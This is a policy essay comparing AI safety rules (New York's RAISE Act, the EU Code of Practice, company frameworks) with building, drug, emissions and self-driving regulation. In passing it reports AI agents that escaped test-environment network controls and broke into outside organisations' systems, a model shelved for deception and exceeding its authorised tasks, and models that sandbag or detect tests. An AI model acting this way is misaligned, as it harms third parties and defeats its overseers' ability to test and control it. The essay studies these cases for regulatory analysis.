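| RAISE, final version | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Published framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | Developer | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
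| White House accord | Adequate internal controls | Outside audits | Depends on the standards due in January | Auditors hired by the companies | No fine, since the accord is voluntary |

None of these sets a maximum chance of harm, so none has an equivalent of the 70-metre stopping distance. Under the two state laws, a developer complies largely by keeping promises it wrote itself.

The maximum fines also differ. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $1.2 billion, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. The European fine is large enough to affect a decision about a release. Under the state laws, the embarrassment of being sued probably deters developers more than the fine does.

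The companies are due to hire the accord's auditors a month before the standards arrive in January, so at first the auditors may only be able to check whether a company has followed its own policies. If the standards specify particular tests, however, the accord could become more demanding than either state law.

### How New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases

In March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) proposed barring large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that did something criminal with little human involvement.

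This outcome rule was about as loose as "cars must be safe", but the bill added checks. A developer had to describe its testing procedure in detail and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. Its safety protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it.

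The legislature kept the ban when it passed the bill that June, but the text in the New York State Senate's records no longer included the yearly audit or the requirement about specific protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the original article, including the ban.

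| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Replacement, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Test records that let others repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regular summaries of risks from the developer's internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Court orders against the developer | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
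| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of the computing cost of training | $10 million | $1 million |

Hochul had a point about the ban's vagueness, since a developer that put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year could not have known whether a court would find that risk unreasonable. But the vagueness doesn't explain why the maximum fine fell by 90%, or why developers no longer have to keep test records that others could use. For a developer that had spent $2 billion on computing, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million in the original bill to $1 million in the final law.

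Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Another motive was to match California, which has some value because a developer can prepare one set of documents for both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the lower fines and the revenue threshold as part of that alignment.

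The final law isn't weaker in every respect. It covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could restore some of the lost detail, though restoring the ban would be much harder.

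### How a risk becomes acceptable under the European Code

The European Code contains something closer to New York's original ban, because a signatory may release a model only if its risks are acceptable. The developer decides what that means by working through these steps:

1. *Identify the risks.* Every developer must consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose.
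2. *Analyse each risk.* The developer imagines how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a likely attacker would. They must also reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms, since some models can recognise a test. The final estimate may be a number or simply a word such as "moderate".
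3. *Set the threshold.* **The developer sets its own threshold here.** It defines measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, and describes which protections each tier calls for. It must justify why following this scheme keeps the risk acceptable. At least one tier has to lie beyond what the model can currently do.
4. *Compare the model with the threshold.* The developer adds a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements and protections that might fail. It chooses the size of the margin too, although the margin must be "appropriate".
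5. *Proceed or stop.* If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting access or adding protections, and then repeat the assessment.

Two developers could follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions about similar models. Suppose their models are equally capable, and each succeeds in 15% of simulated break-ins. One developer has set the tier that calls for stronger protections at 10%, and the other at 30%. The first must add the protections before release, while the second can release its model without them. If the second developer allowed a margin of 20 percentage points, it would also have to treat its model as having reached the tier.

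CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting the criteria in advance stops developers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This claim is probably too strong, because the Code lets developers update their frameworks. But they must record how and why they made each change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, so officials will be able to see if a developer has moved its threshold.

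By the time it releases the model, the developer must also send the AI Office a report justifying its decision. The report includes the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim one. The developer does not need the office's approval before release, so the report is more useful for investigating a model than for stopping a dangerous one on its first day.

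The Code provides an earlier check by requiring tests by independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the process or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer might search by keeping a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must treat the missing tests as a source of uncertainty when judging the risk. The exception for failed searches is understandable in a field with few experts, but it gives a company in a hurry less reason to search hard.

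In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 98% of experts thought that independent audits before release were technically feasible. Between 62% and 87% agreed that such audits would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. The survey recorded expert opinion and did not test whether audits work. Still, the feasibility result makes it harder to defend New York's removal of the yearly audit on the ground that nobody could carry one out.

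### What the companies had promised by late 2025

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, before California or New York required them. Some may have expected regulation, but reputation and their voluntary promises more likely explain the frameworks. In the final text of RAISE, New York's legislature described frameworks as a practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily.

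The laws could still improve the content of the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The researchers, who work at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion and quoted the passage that supported the score, making 780 judgements that the companies could check and dispute.

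Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the gap without inventing anything new. The difference between the median and the combined best practices was largest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the scores were 20% and 75%.

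Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Without internal auditors or a risk executive, an outside evaluator has to rely on documents and answers from staff who may want the model released.

The wording of the frameworks would also make it hard for an outsider to show that a company had broken one. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" that nobody could measure. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so a company could carry on without breaking its framework.

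SB 53 and RAISE both punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives company lawyers a reason to remove the details that would make a framework useful. A company that promises to stop if its model succeeds in 10% of simulated break-ins takes a legal risk, while one that promises to "respond appropriately" takes almost none. RAISE requires a framework to describe the company's approach "in detail", but an attorney general would have to persuade a court that a particular description was not detailed enough.

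The grades are limited evidence of how companies behave. Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promised rather than what engineers did, so a company could test its models thoroughly and still score poorly if it wrote little about it. They also looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was. The criteria came from an earlier proposal by a group that included one of the graders, and other experts might weight them differently. The scores are now a year old and show how little the companies had committed to do before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Grading the same twelve companies again would help test whether those powers have mattered.

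### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after its own tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards on alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

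This clearly counts as withholding a product. OpenAI cited its own standards, so company policy is the most likely direct cause. Concern for its reputation probably helped make those standards strict. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that had escaped its controls, and few customers would want another one that exceeded its instructions.

The law may also have contributed, since the Commission had gained the power to impose large fines less than two months earlier. But there is no public evidence, such as a memo from OpenAI's lawyers citing Article 55, that the company shelved the model to avoid a fine. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The delay to customers was fairly short in this case, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

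In August, Anthropic published a risk report that covered how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data and concluded in November that the report had understated the acceleration. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

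METR was most likely able to make this correction because company policy allowed it, since none of the laws in the table gives an evaluator a general right to see a company's research data. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, and that OpenAI's chief executive made the same promise. Anthropic still decided which of METR's evidence the public could see. It redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

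Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had reached its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's criticism may have played a part. Securities law is another plausible cause, because a company that understates an important risk to investors can face lawsuits. AI law is a less likely cause, because RAISE, which will ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wasn't yet in force and exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

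The admission changed what Anthropic told people, which is different from changing what it built.

### The Commission's first cases

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The Commission can therefore stop a release, which Rosenbacke and colleagues say outside evaluators cannot do. Evaluators can ask questions, warn and publish, but the company decides whether to release the model.

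The first cases will probably concern models that escaped their test environments. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past restrictions on their network access and broke into another company's systems. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The search was a change in behaviour, and its timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. Anthropic was more likely acting out of concern for its reputation than under a legal order, since the Commission's powers had only just taken effect or were about to.

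According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission has therefore started to use its powers, but it hasn't yet established that either company broke the law.

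The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover these tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. Based on the wording alone, their argument is strong when the company has never sold the model.

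It is weaker if the agents were running on a model that was already on sale. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, so once the Act applies to a model, its developer can't ignore dangers that arise in the laboratory. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the rules can apply to a model used only inside a company, if the company needs it for a process essential to a product or service it provides to others. The Commission could argue that safety testing is such a process, although this would stretch the FAQ's wording.

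An exemption for research makes sense when an experiment can harm only the people running it, but much less sense when a model under test can reach a stranger's computer. Reading the exemption broadly would also have the odd result that a company's duties would be lightest when it knew least about what its model could do.

Even if the Act applies, the Commission may have to show that it can penalise conduct from before August. It would also have to establish when the companies knew enough to report. Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it becomes aware of its model's involvement. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If the five days start only when a company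 understands what happened, a company that investigates slowly gets more time.

New York's final law might not have covered the incidents. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The broader version passed in June 2025 covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A regulator would have been much more likely to hear about the agents under that wording.

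### Too much and too little

Critics of detailed processes can find support in a statement by the chairs who drafted the Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chairs said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. But the Act's computing threshold stays the same while training runs grow, and the chairs cited estimates that it would cover hundreds of models within a few years. A company whose model is far behind the best ones might then have to write a framework, review it every year and keep documents for ten years, with little benefit to safety. The Code reduces the work for small companies and for models no more dangerous than ones already assessed, but a company still has to show that it qualifies.

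The same process can miss important dangers, because a developer can plan only for risks that it thinks of. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators usually rely on companies to foresee and control risks, but an autonomous system may reach its goal in a way that nobody expected. They also think that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing such risks. They are mainly concerned with companies that use AI, but the agents that left their test environments suggest that developers have the same problem.

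Officials also need the skill to assess the reports they receive. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. Reporting doesn't constrain a developer much if no official has both the expertise and the time to find flaws in the report.

A bare duty of safety avoids both problems in principle, since it covers every danger and requires no paperwork from a developer whose model is harmless. But it gives a regulator nothing to inspect. Suppose New York had kept only its ban on unreasonable risk, and an official visited a developer the week before a release. The developer could say its engineers considered the risk reasonable. The official would have no threshold to compare with the model, no test results to ask for, and no way to show the engineers were wrong until something terrible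 happened.

Under the European Code, the same official could ask which tier the model had reached, read the random samples and notice that nobody had tested the protections against an attacker. A missing test is much easier to prove than an unreasonable risk. But the official might spend months pursuing a late report while a well-documented model caused harm, so the Code's procedures can't entirely replace a duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

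New York's bill of March 2025 would have given officials evidence through test records and a yearly audit, and its ban would have covered dangers that the developer's protocol left out. Developers had reason to dislike a ban whose limits they couldn't know, but the legislature could have made it clearer by stating what evidence would count. Under the law that takes effect in January, a developer that discovers a danger its framework doesn't mention could probably release the model anyway, provided it doesn't mislead anyone about the risk.

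## Does requiring a check make an outcome rule work?

New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases and its yearly audit before the law took effect, so nobody will learn what effect either would have had. Older laws offer better evidence because governments sometimes removed or added checks in industries already selling products. New Zealand removed a check on houses, and the United States added one on medicines.

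### New Zealand's leaking houses

A 1986 review found New Zealand's building rules expensive to follow and too rigid to allow cheaper methods. The Building Act 1991 replaced them with goals, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders decide how to meet those goals. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, explains that a builder could use a solution the new Building Industry Authority had already accepted or seek approval for a different one. Either the local council or a private certifier could confirm that a building complied, and councils had to accept the private certificates.

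Many builders chose monolithic cladding, which gives a wall a smooth, seamless face. From the mid-1990s, owners began to find water getting behind it and rotting the timber. May, writing in 2004, cited reports of up to 18,000 affected homes. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* gives a later figure of up to nearly 90,000 buildings. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers thought 42,000 homes was more likely and estimated the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

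Inspection was the first safeguard to fail. The Act did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction, when an inspector can most easily see how a wall will keep water out. Many private certifiers had little training, and neither they nor the councils knew how to judge the new cladding. Developers could choose to build in a lenient council's area, and then choose between that council and a private certifier. Some councils were also lenient with builders because they wanted development. May calls the result a race to the bottom.

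The code's goals were also vague. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), which covered the leaks, went to the Building Industry Authority. According to May, it criticised the code for having no objective about providing shelter and for giving little detail on keeping moisture out. An inspector who suspected a wall would leak had no approved method to compare it with.

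Builders' liability should have made up for some of this, but the damage stayed hidden inside the walls for years. Even people who knew about it had reasons to keep quiet. Investigators believed that owners feared for the value of their houses and builders feared the repair bills, the NZ Herald reported. It also reported, from a later part of the investigation, that owners who sued found the process slow and expensive. The 1991 Act also barred claims more than ten years after the work.

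When the bills arrived, many of the people responsible couldn't pay them. Several large Auckland building firms went into receivership. Certifiers needed insurance to operate, and insurers stopped offering it, which put Auckland's second-largest certification firm out of business. A firm can usually afford to repair one bad house, but the same faulty design had gone into hundreds, so the claims came together. Owners then turned to the councils, which still had money. New Zealand law could make a council pay the whole of a shared debt when the builder had disappeared, so local taxpayers covered losses that the threat of liability was supposed to prevent.

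It is less clear how much of this to blame on the 1991 Act. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. During the 1990s, New Zealand had also started to allow wall framing made of untreated timber, which rots much faster when it gets wet. May concludes that leaks would probably have happened under the old rules too, but that officials would very likely have caught them before they became a crisis. Vancouver's experience casts some doubt on the second claim, because authorities there stopped the use of the cladding only after British Columbia had a leaking-apartment crisis of its own, with damage usually put at about C$4 billion.

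Both New Zealand inquiries recommended keeping the performance goals and improving the checks, and the Building Act 2004 broadly did so. But BRANZ (2020), a New Zealand building research organisation, cited several studies that had found leaks in houses less than ten years old. Weak checks probably made the crisis bigger and longer, but stronger checks alone did not stop new houses from leaking.

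### Proof that a medicine works

People eventually notice a leaking wall, but they may never notice that a medicine is useless, because many patients get better anyway. For example, 60% of people might recover from an illness without treatment. A doctor who gives 20 patients a new drug and sees 14 recover may be impressed, but a useless drug would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. If the drug raised the recovery rate to 70%, a trial would need about 350 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

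American law nevertheless relied mostly on policing drugs after sale until 1962. Under a 1938 statute, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. For effectiveness, the law used an outcome rule that put the burden of proof on the government. If a drug was safe but useless, the FDA generally had to wait until it was on the market and then prove in court that its label was false or misleading.

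The 1962 amendments required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. Congress acted after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The problem with thalidomide was its safety, however, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market under the old law.

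The amendments also applied to drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938. From 1966, expert panels at the National Academy of Sciences reviewed more than 3,000 of these products and over 16,000 claims about what they could treat. By 1984 the FDA had classified 2,225 products as effective and 1,051 as not effective, with 167 still pending. About 30% of the products had failed a test of effectiveness that their makers did not have to meet before selling them. Some of those 1,051 may have worked, since a drug failed if its maker lacked good evidence, but the old rule against false claims had left many unproven medicines in pharmacies.

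Companies resisted withdrawing these products. Upjohn defended Panalba, a popular combination of two antibiotics, by pointing to the many doctors who prescribed it, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that commercial success was not substantial evidence of effectiveness. The review was also so slow that a court ordered the FDA in 1972 to speed it up. Companies could usually keep selling a product until the agency finished reviewing it, so the check constrained new drugs much sooner than old ones.

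The best-known criticism is economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Peltzman found that American companies introduced roughly 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments but only about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict what would have happened without the amendments, and attributed essentially the whole fall to them.

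Fewer new drugs might be good if the missing ones were useless. To test whether they were, Peltzman looked at how sales of new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them. If the amendments had kept out many bad drugs, drugs introduced before 1962 should have lost more of their sales than later ones as doctors discovered their mistakes. He found little sign of this. He concluded that doctors had been avoiding ineffective drugs fairly well on their own, and that the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

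The first of three main replies is that doctors cannot reliably learn whether a drug works from their own patients, as the example of the 20 patients suggests. A useless drug could then sell well for decades, and Peltzman's method would count it as a success. The 1,051 failures support this reply, although many may have been minor products with little effect on a measure based on sales.

The second is that new drug introductions had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, the American rules roughly doubled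 the research cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but much less than the whole decline.

The third concerns when the check began. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the agency's reviewers were already asking about effectiveness in the 1950s, reasoning that nobody could judge whether a drug's risks were acceptable without knowing its benefits. If so, the check was partly in place before 1962, and a simple before-and-after comparison will mismeasure its effect.

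None of the replies shows that the amendments did no harm. Delaying a good drug can cause deaths, as selling a bad one can, but the victims of delay are harder to identify. Both sides' arguments still imply that the new rule constrained drug makers more than the old one. The old rule left hundreds of unproven products on sale, and the new one removed many of them and delayed or prevented others. Whether the benefits outweighed the harm depends on how many of the lost drugs would have worked.

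### How Volkswagen passed the test

Emissions law set a numerical limit, which the 1991 building code did not. In the United States, diesel cars like Volkswagen's could emit at most 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A laboratory measured emissions while the car ran on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. Everyone knew what a car had to do to pass, and Volkswagen's cars passed the laboratory test.

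Volkswagen's cars passed because their software could detect the test. It used information such as the position of the steering wheel, which stays still while the car's wheels turn on the test rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen broke the law by doing this, because American law already banned such "defeat devices".

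Regulators learned of this from outside research. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a small nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving with portable equipment. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was mostly within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but they still failed when California's regulator retested them. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels. By its own count, about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

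The problem was wider than Volkswagen, although its engineers did choose to cheat and BMW's result suggests that an honest manufacturer could meet the limit. The Regulatory Review describes how American truck-engine makers met a laboratory limit in the 1990s with engines whose computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix after a period on the road. In 2014 the same nonprofit found that 15 new diesel cars from several manufacturers emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit in real driving. When a test covers only a narrow range of driving, a company can exploit it without secret software.

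Cary Coglianese concludes in the essay that outcome rules work only when someone can verify how a firm actually performs. He wants governments to keep such rules but plan how they will monitor firms that use the freedom the rules allow. In another essay for The Regulatory Review, he adds that a test can fail even when everyone obeys it. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Adults struggled with them too, and some left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The regulators later required containers that were hard for children to open but manageable for adults.

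Volkswagen could hide its breach because the test procedure was predictable, but the precise limit made the breach possible to prove. The researchers in West Virginia could show that something was wrong by comparing their readings with a published limit. Under a bare duty not to pollute unreasonably, the company could have argued for years about what was reasonable.

European regulators kept the limit, but since 2017 they have also required new types of car to pass a test on public roads, where changes in traffic, weather and route make conditions less predictable. In the road test, cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later up to 1.43 times. Roadside measurements have since generally found much lower emissions from new diesels. The same problem is harder to solve for AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

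### A duty to show that a car can drive itself

In June 2026 the United Nations vehicle forum approved rules for automated driving that fall between a fixed test and a bare goal. The manufacturer must show that its system is safe, but mostly chooses how to show it. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical requirements in two votes, because two international agreements cover vehicle rules. The 62 parties to the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition.

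The rules for the 1958 group are not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that this was expected to take about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives governments six months to object. Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 governments (at least 13) object. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides whether to put the requirements into national law.

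Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes what a manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system covering the car from development to retirement, with internal and independent external audits;
- a description of where the system will drive, including the roads, speeds, weather and light;
- results from track tests, public roads and simulation, with evidence that the simulation is realistic;
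- a safety case that uses all this to argue that no unreasonable risk remains;
- a data recorder, and a process for monitoring the cars in use and reporting safety problems to the authorities.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car will stop for a pedestrian at night", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The cameras and radar must detect a person in dark clothing from far enough away, the software must classify the person correctly, and the brakes must respond in time. The manufacturer also has to explain why the tests represent the streets where the car will drive. A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the argument, for instance by asking why nobody tested in heavy rain.

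But the rules still set no numerical pass mark. The system "shall not cause a collision", and the benchmark remains the competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that would have each manufacturer explain how it has interpreted that driver and would allow several methods. Two companies could therefore interpret the benchmark differently and both pass. Officials have been drafting shared guidance to reduce such differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance aims to advise on evidence and harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspectors apply the rules. China is writing more detailed national requirements on top of the global text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

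The effect of requiring a safety case will depend largely on who reviews it. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, an authority can demand demonstrations, order more tests or refuse approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly steps in after something has gone wrong. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asked for objective criteria and for companies to report the miles their vehicles drive. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the global text. The federal regulator is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the deadline for comments as July 2027.

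Some American states fill part of the gap. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require companies to certify themselves through an official channel and report crashes. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit first. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country within days. Georgia would have had no permit to suspend, but Ahsan and colleagues point out that permits also demand the most staff and expertise from the state.

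A required reviewer may still fail to check the work properly. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that those involved had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. About 40% of the hazards in the safety case were still open and another 30% were unclassified. A competent reader might have stopped it after an afternoon's reading, but the defence ministry accepted the work and its independent adviser did not object.

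The United Nations system has a weakness similar to New Zealand's. A manufacturer could apply for approval in whichever country it expects to be most lenient, then sell the car in the others without further checks. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's provision on the competencies of approval authorities also covered authorities in receiving countries, Britain answered that it covered only those granting an approval. Countries have more reason to protect their reputations than Auckland's certifiers did, and the shared guidance should help. But nobody knows yet how strict the approving countries will be, since no authority has approved a car under the regulation. Driverless taxis already crash less often than human drivers, but most of their growing record comes from American cities that had no such regime.

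### Must the state write the test?

The FDA's experience suggests that a rule can require a check without specifying all of it. In 1962, Congress required evidence from controlled trials and gave the FDA the power to reject drugs. It did not specify how many patients each trial needed or what to measure, and no official could have done that for drugs that chemists had not yet invented. The agency added general criteria for a well-controlled study in 1970, and the Supreme Court upheld its approach in 1973. Companies still design their own trials, but they can't substitute sales figures or testimonials.

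Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend a similar starting point for the most capable AI systems in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They distinguish principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", from rules that prescribe specific behaviour, such as following a named test protocol. They want governments to start mostly with principles, have regulators and independent experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and quickly hire people who can do this monitoring. They recommend making requirements more specific as good methods emerge, though some can be specific already, such as a list of the information a developer has to report.

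Their main reason is that officials find it much easier to judge a safety practice than to invent one. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and know their own models best, while the risks and the methods for measuring them keep changing. A further reason is the familiar worry that a fixed test would soon be outdated and would discourage developers from finding a better one. A company that instead has to persuade a sceptical official can present new evidence as soon as it has it.

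Builder-written tests also fit the product better. A driverless lorry on a desert motorway can fail in very different ways from a driverless minibus near a primary school, and a single track test would probably miss most of those failures. In principle, a safety case makes engineers write down the situations that worry them, although fear of lawsuits may discourage them from doing so.

Fixed tests have strong advantages. If every company runs the same test, a regulator can rank their products and notice when one is unusually bad. A company that writes its own test can choose a favourable one, perhaps without realising it. The result of a fixed test is also harder to dispute. If a car hits 3 dummies out of 50 and the limit is 1, an official can block it without having to win a debate about what "unreasonable" means against a company with better lawyers and more engineers. Small companies benefit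 too, because they learn what they have to do without hiring a team to write a 300-page argument.

Schuett and colleagues accept much of this. They assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, but admit that this could support either side, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle might also game a rule. They also note that American nuclear regulators went in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles. Their proposal depends on several other assumptions, including that regulators have or will soon have enough expertise to judge developers' work, and that the few companies involved can cope with legal uncertainty. They say more specific rules might be better if one of these assumptions is wrong.

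The assumption about regulators looks weakest. New Zealand had the principles and the freedom to innovate, but its councils and certifiers couldn't judge the new cladding. A government that adopts the first part of the proposal and postpones the hiring would get something close to the Building Act 1991. This is a real danger, because paying experts enough to keep them out of AI companies costs much more than passing a principle. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) also proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain. That regulator would face the same problem, as the AI Office does under the European Code of Practice.

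Regulators can also combine the two kinds of test. At the American meat plants, government inspectors check the plants' own contamination plans and also test samples for Salmonella against a fixed standard. May reports that the limits for E. coli were not enforceable, because scientists lacked the data to set them. Someone must still act on bad results. Inspectors did not act against one ConAgra plant despite repeated problems from January 2001, and in the summer of 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of beef linked to an E. coli outbreak. The European Union's approval rules for automated driving also combine the two. Because the systems are so complex, the European Commission requires documentation from manufacturers in addition to performance requirements and tests.

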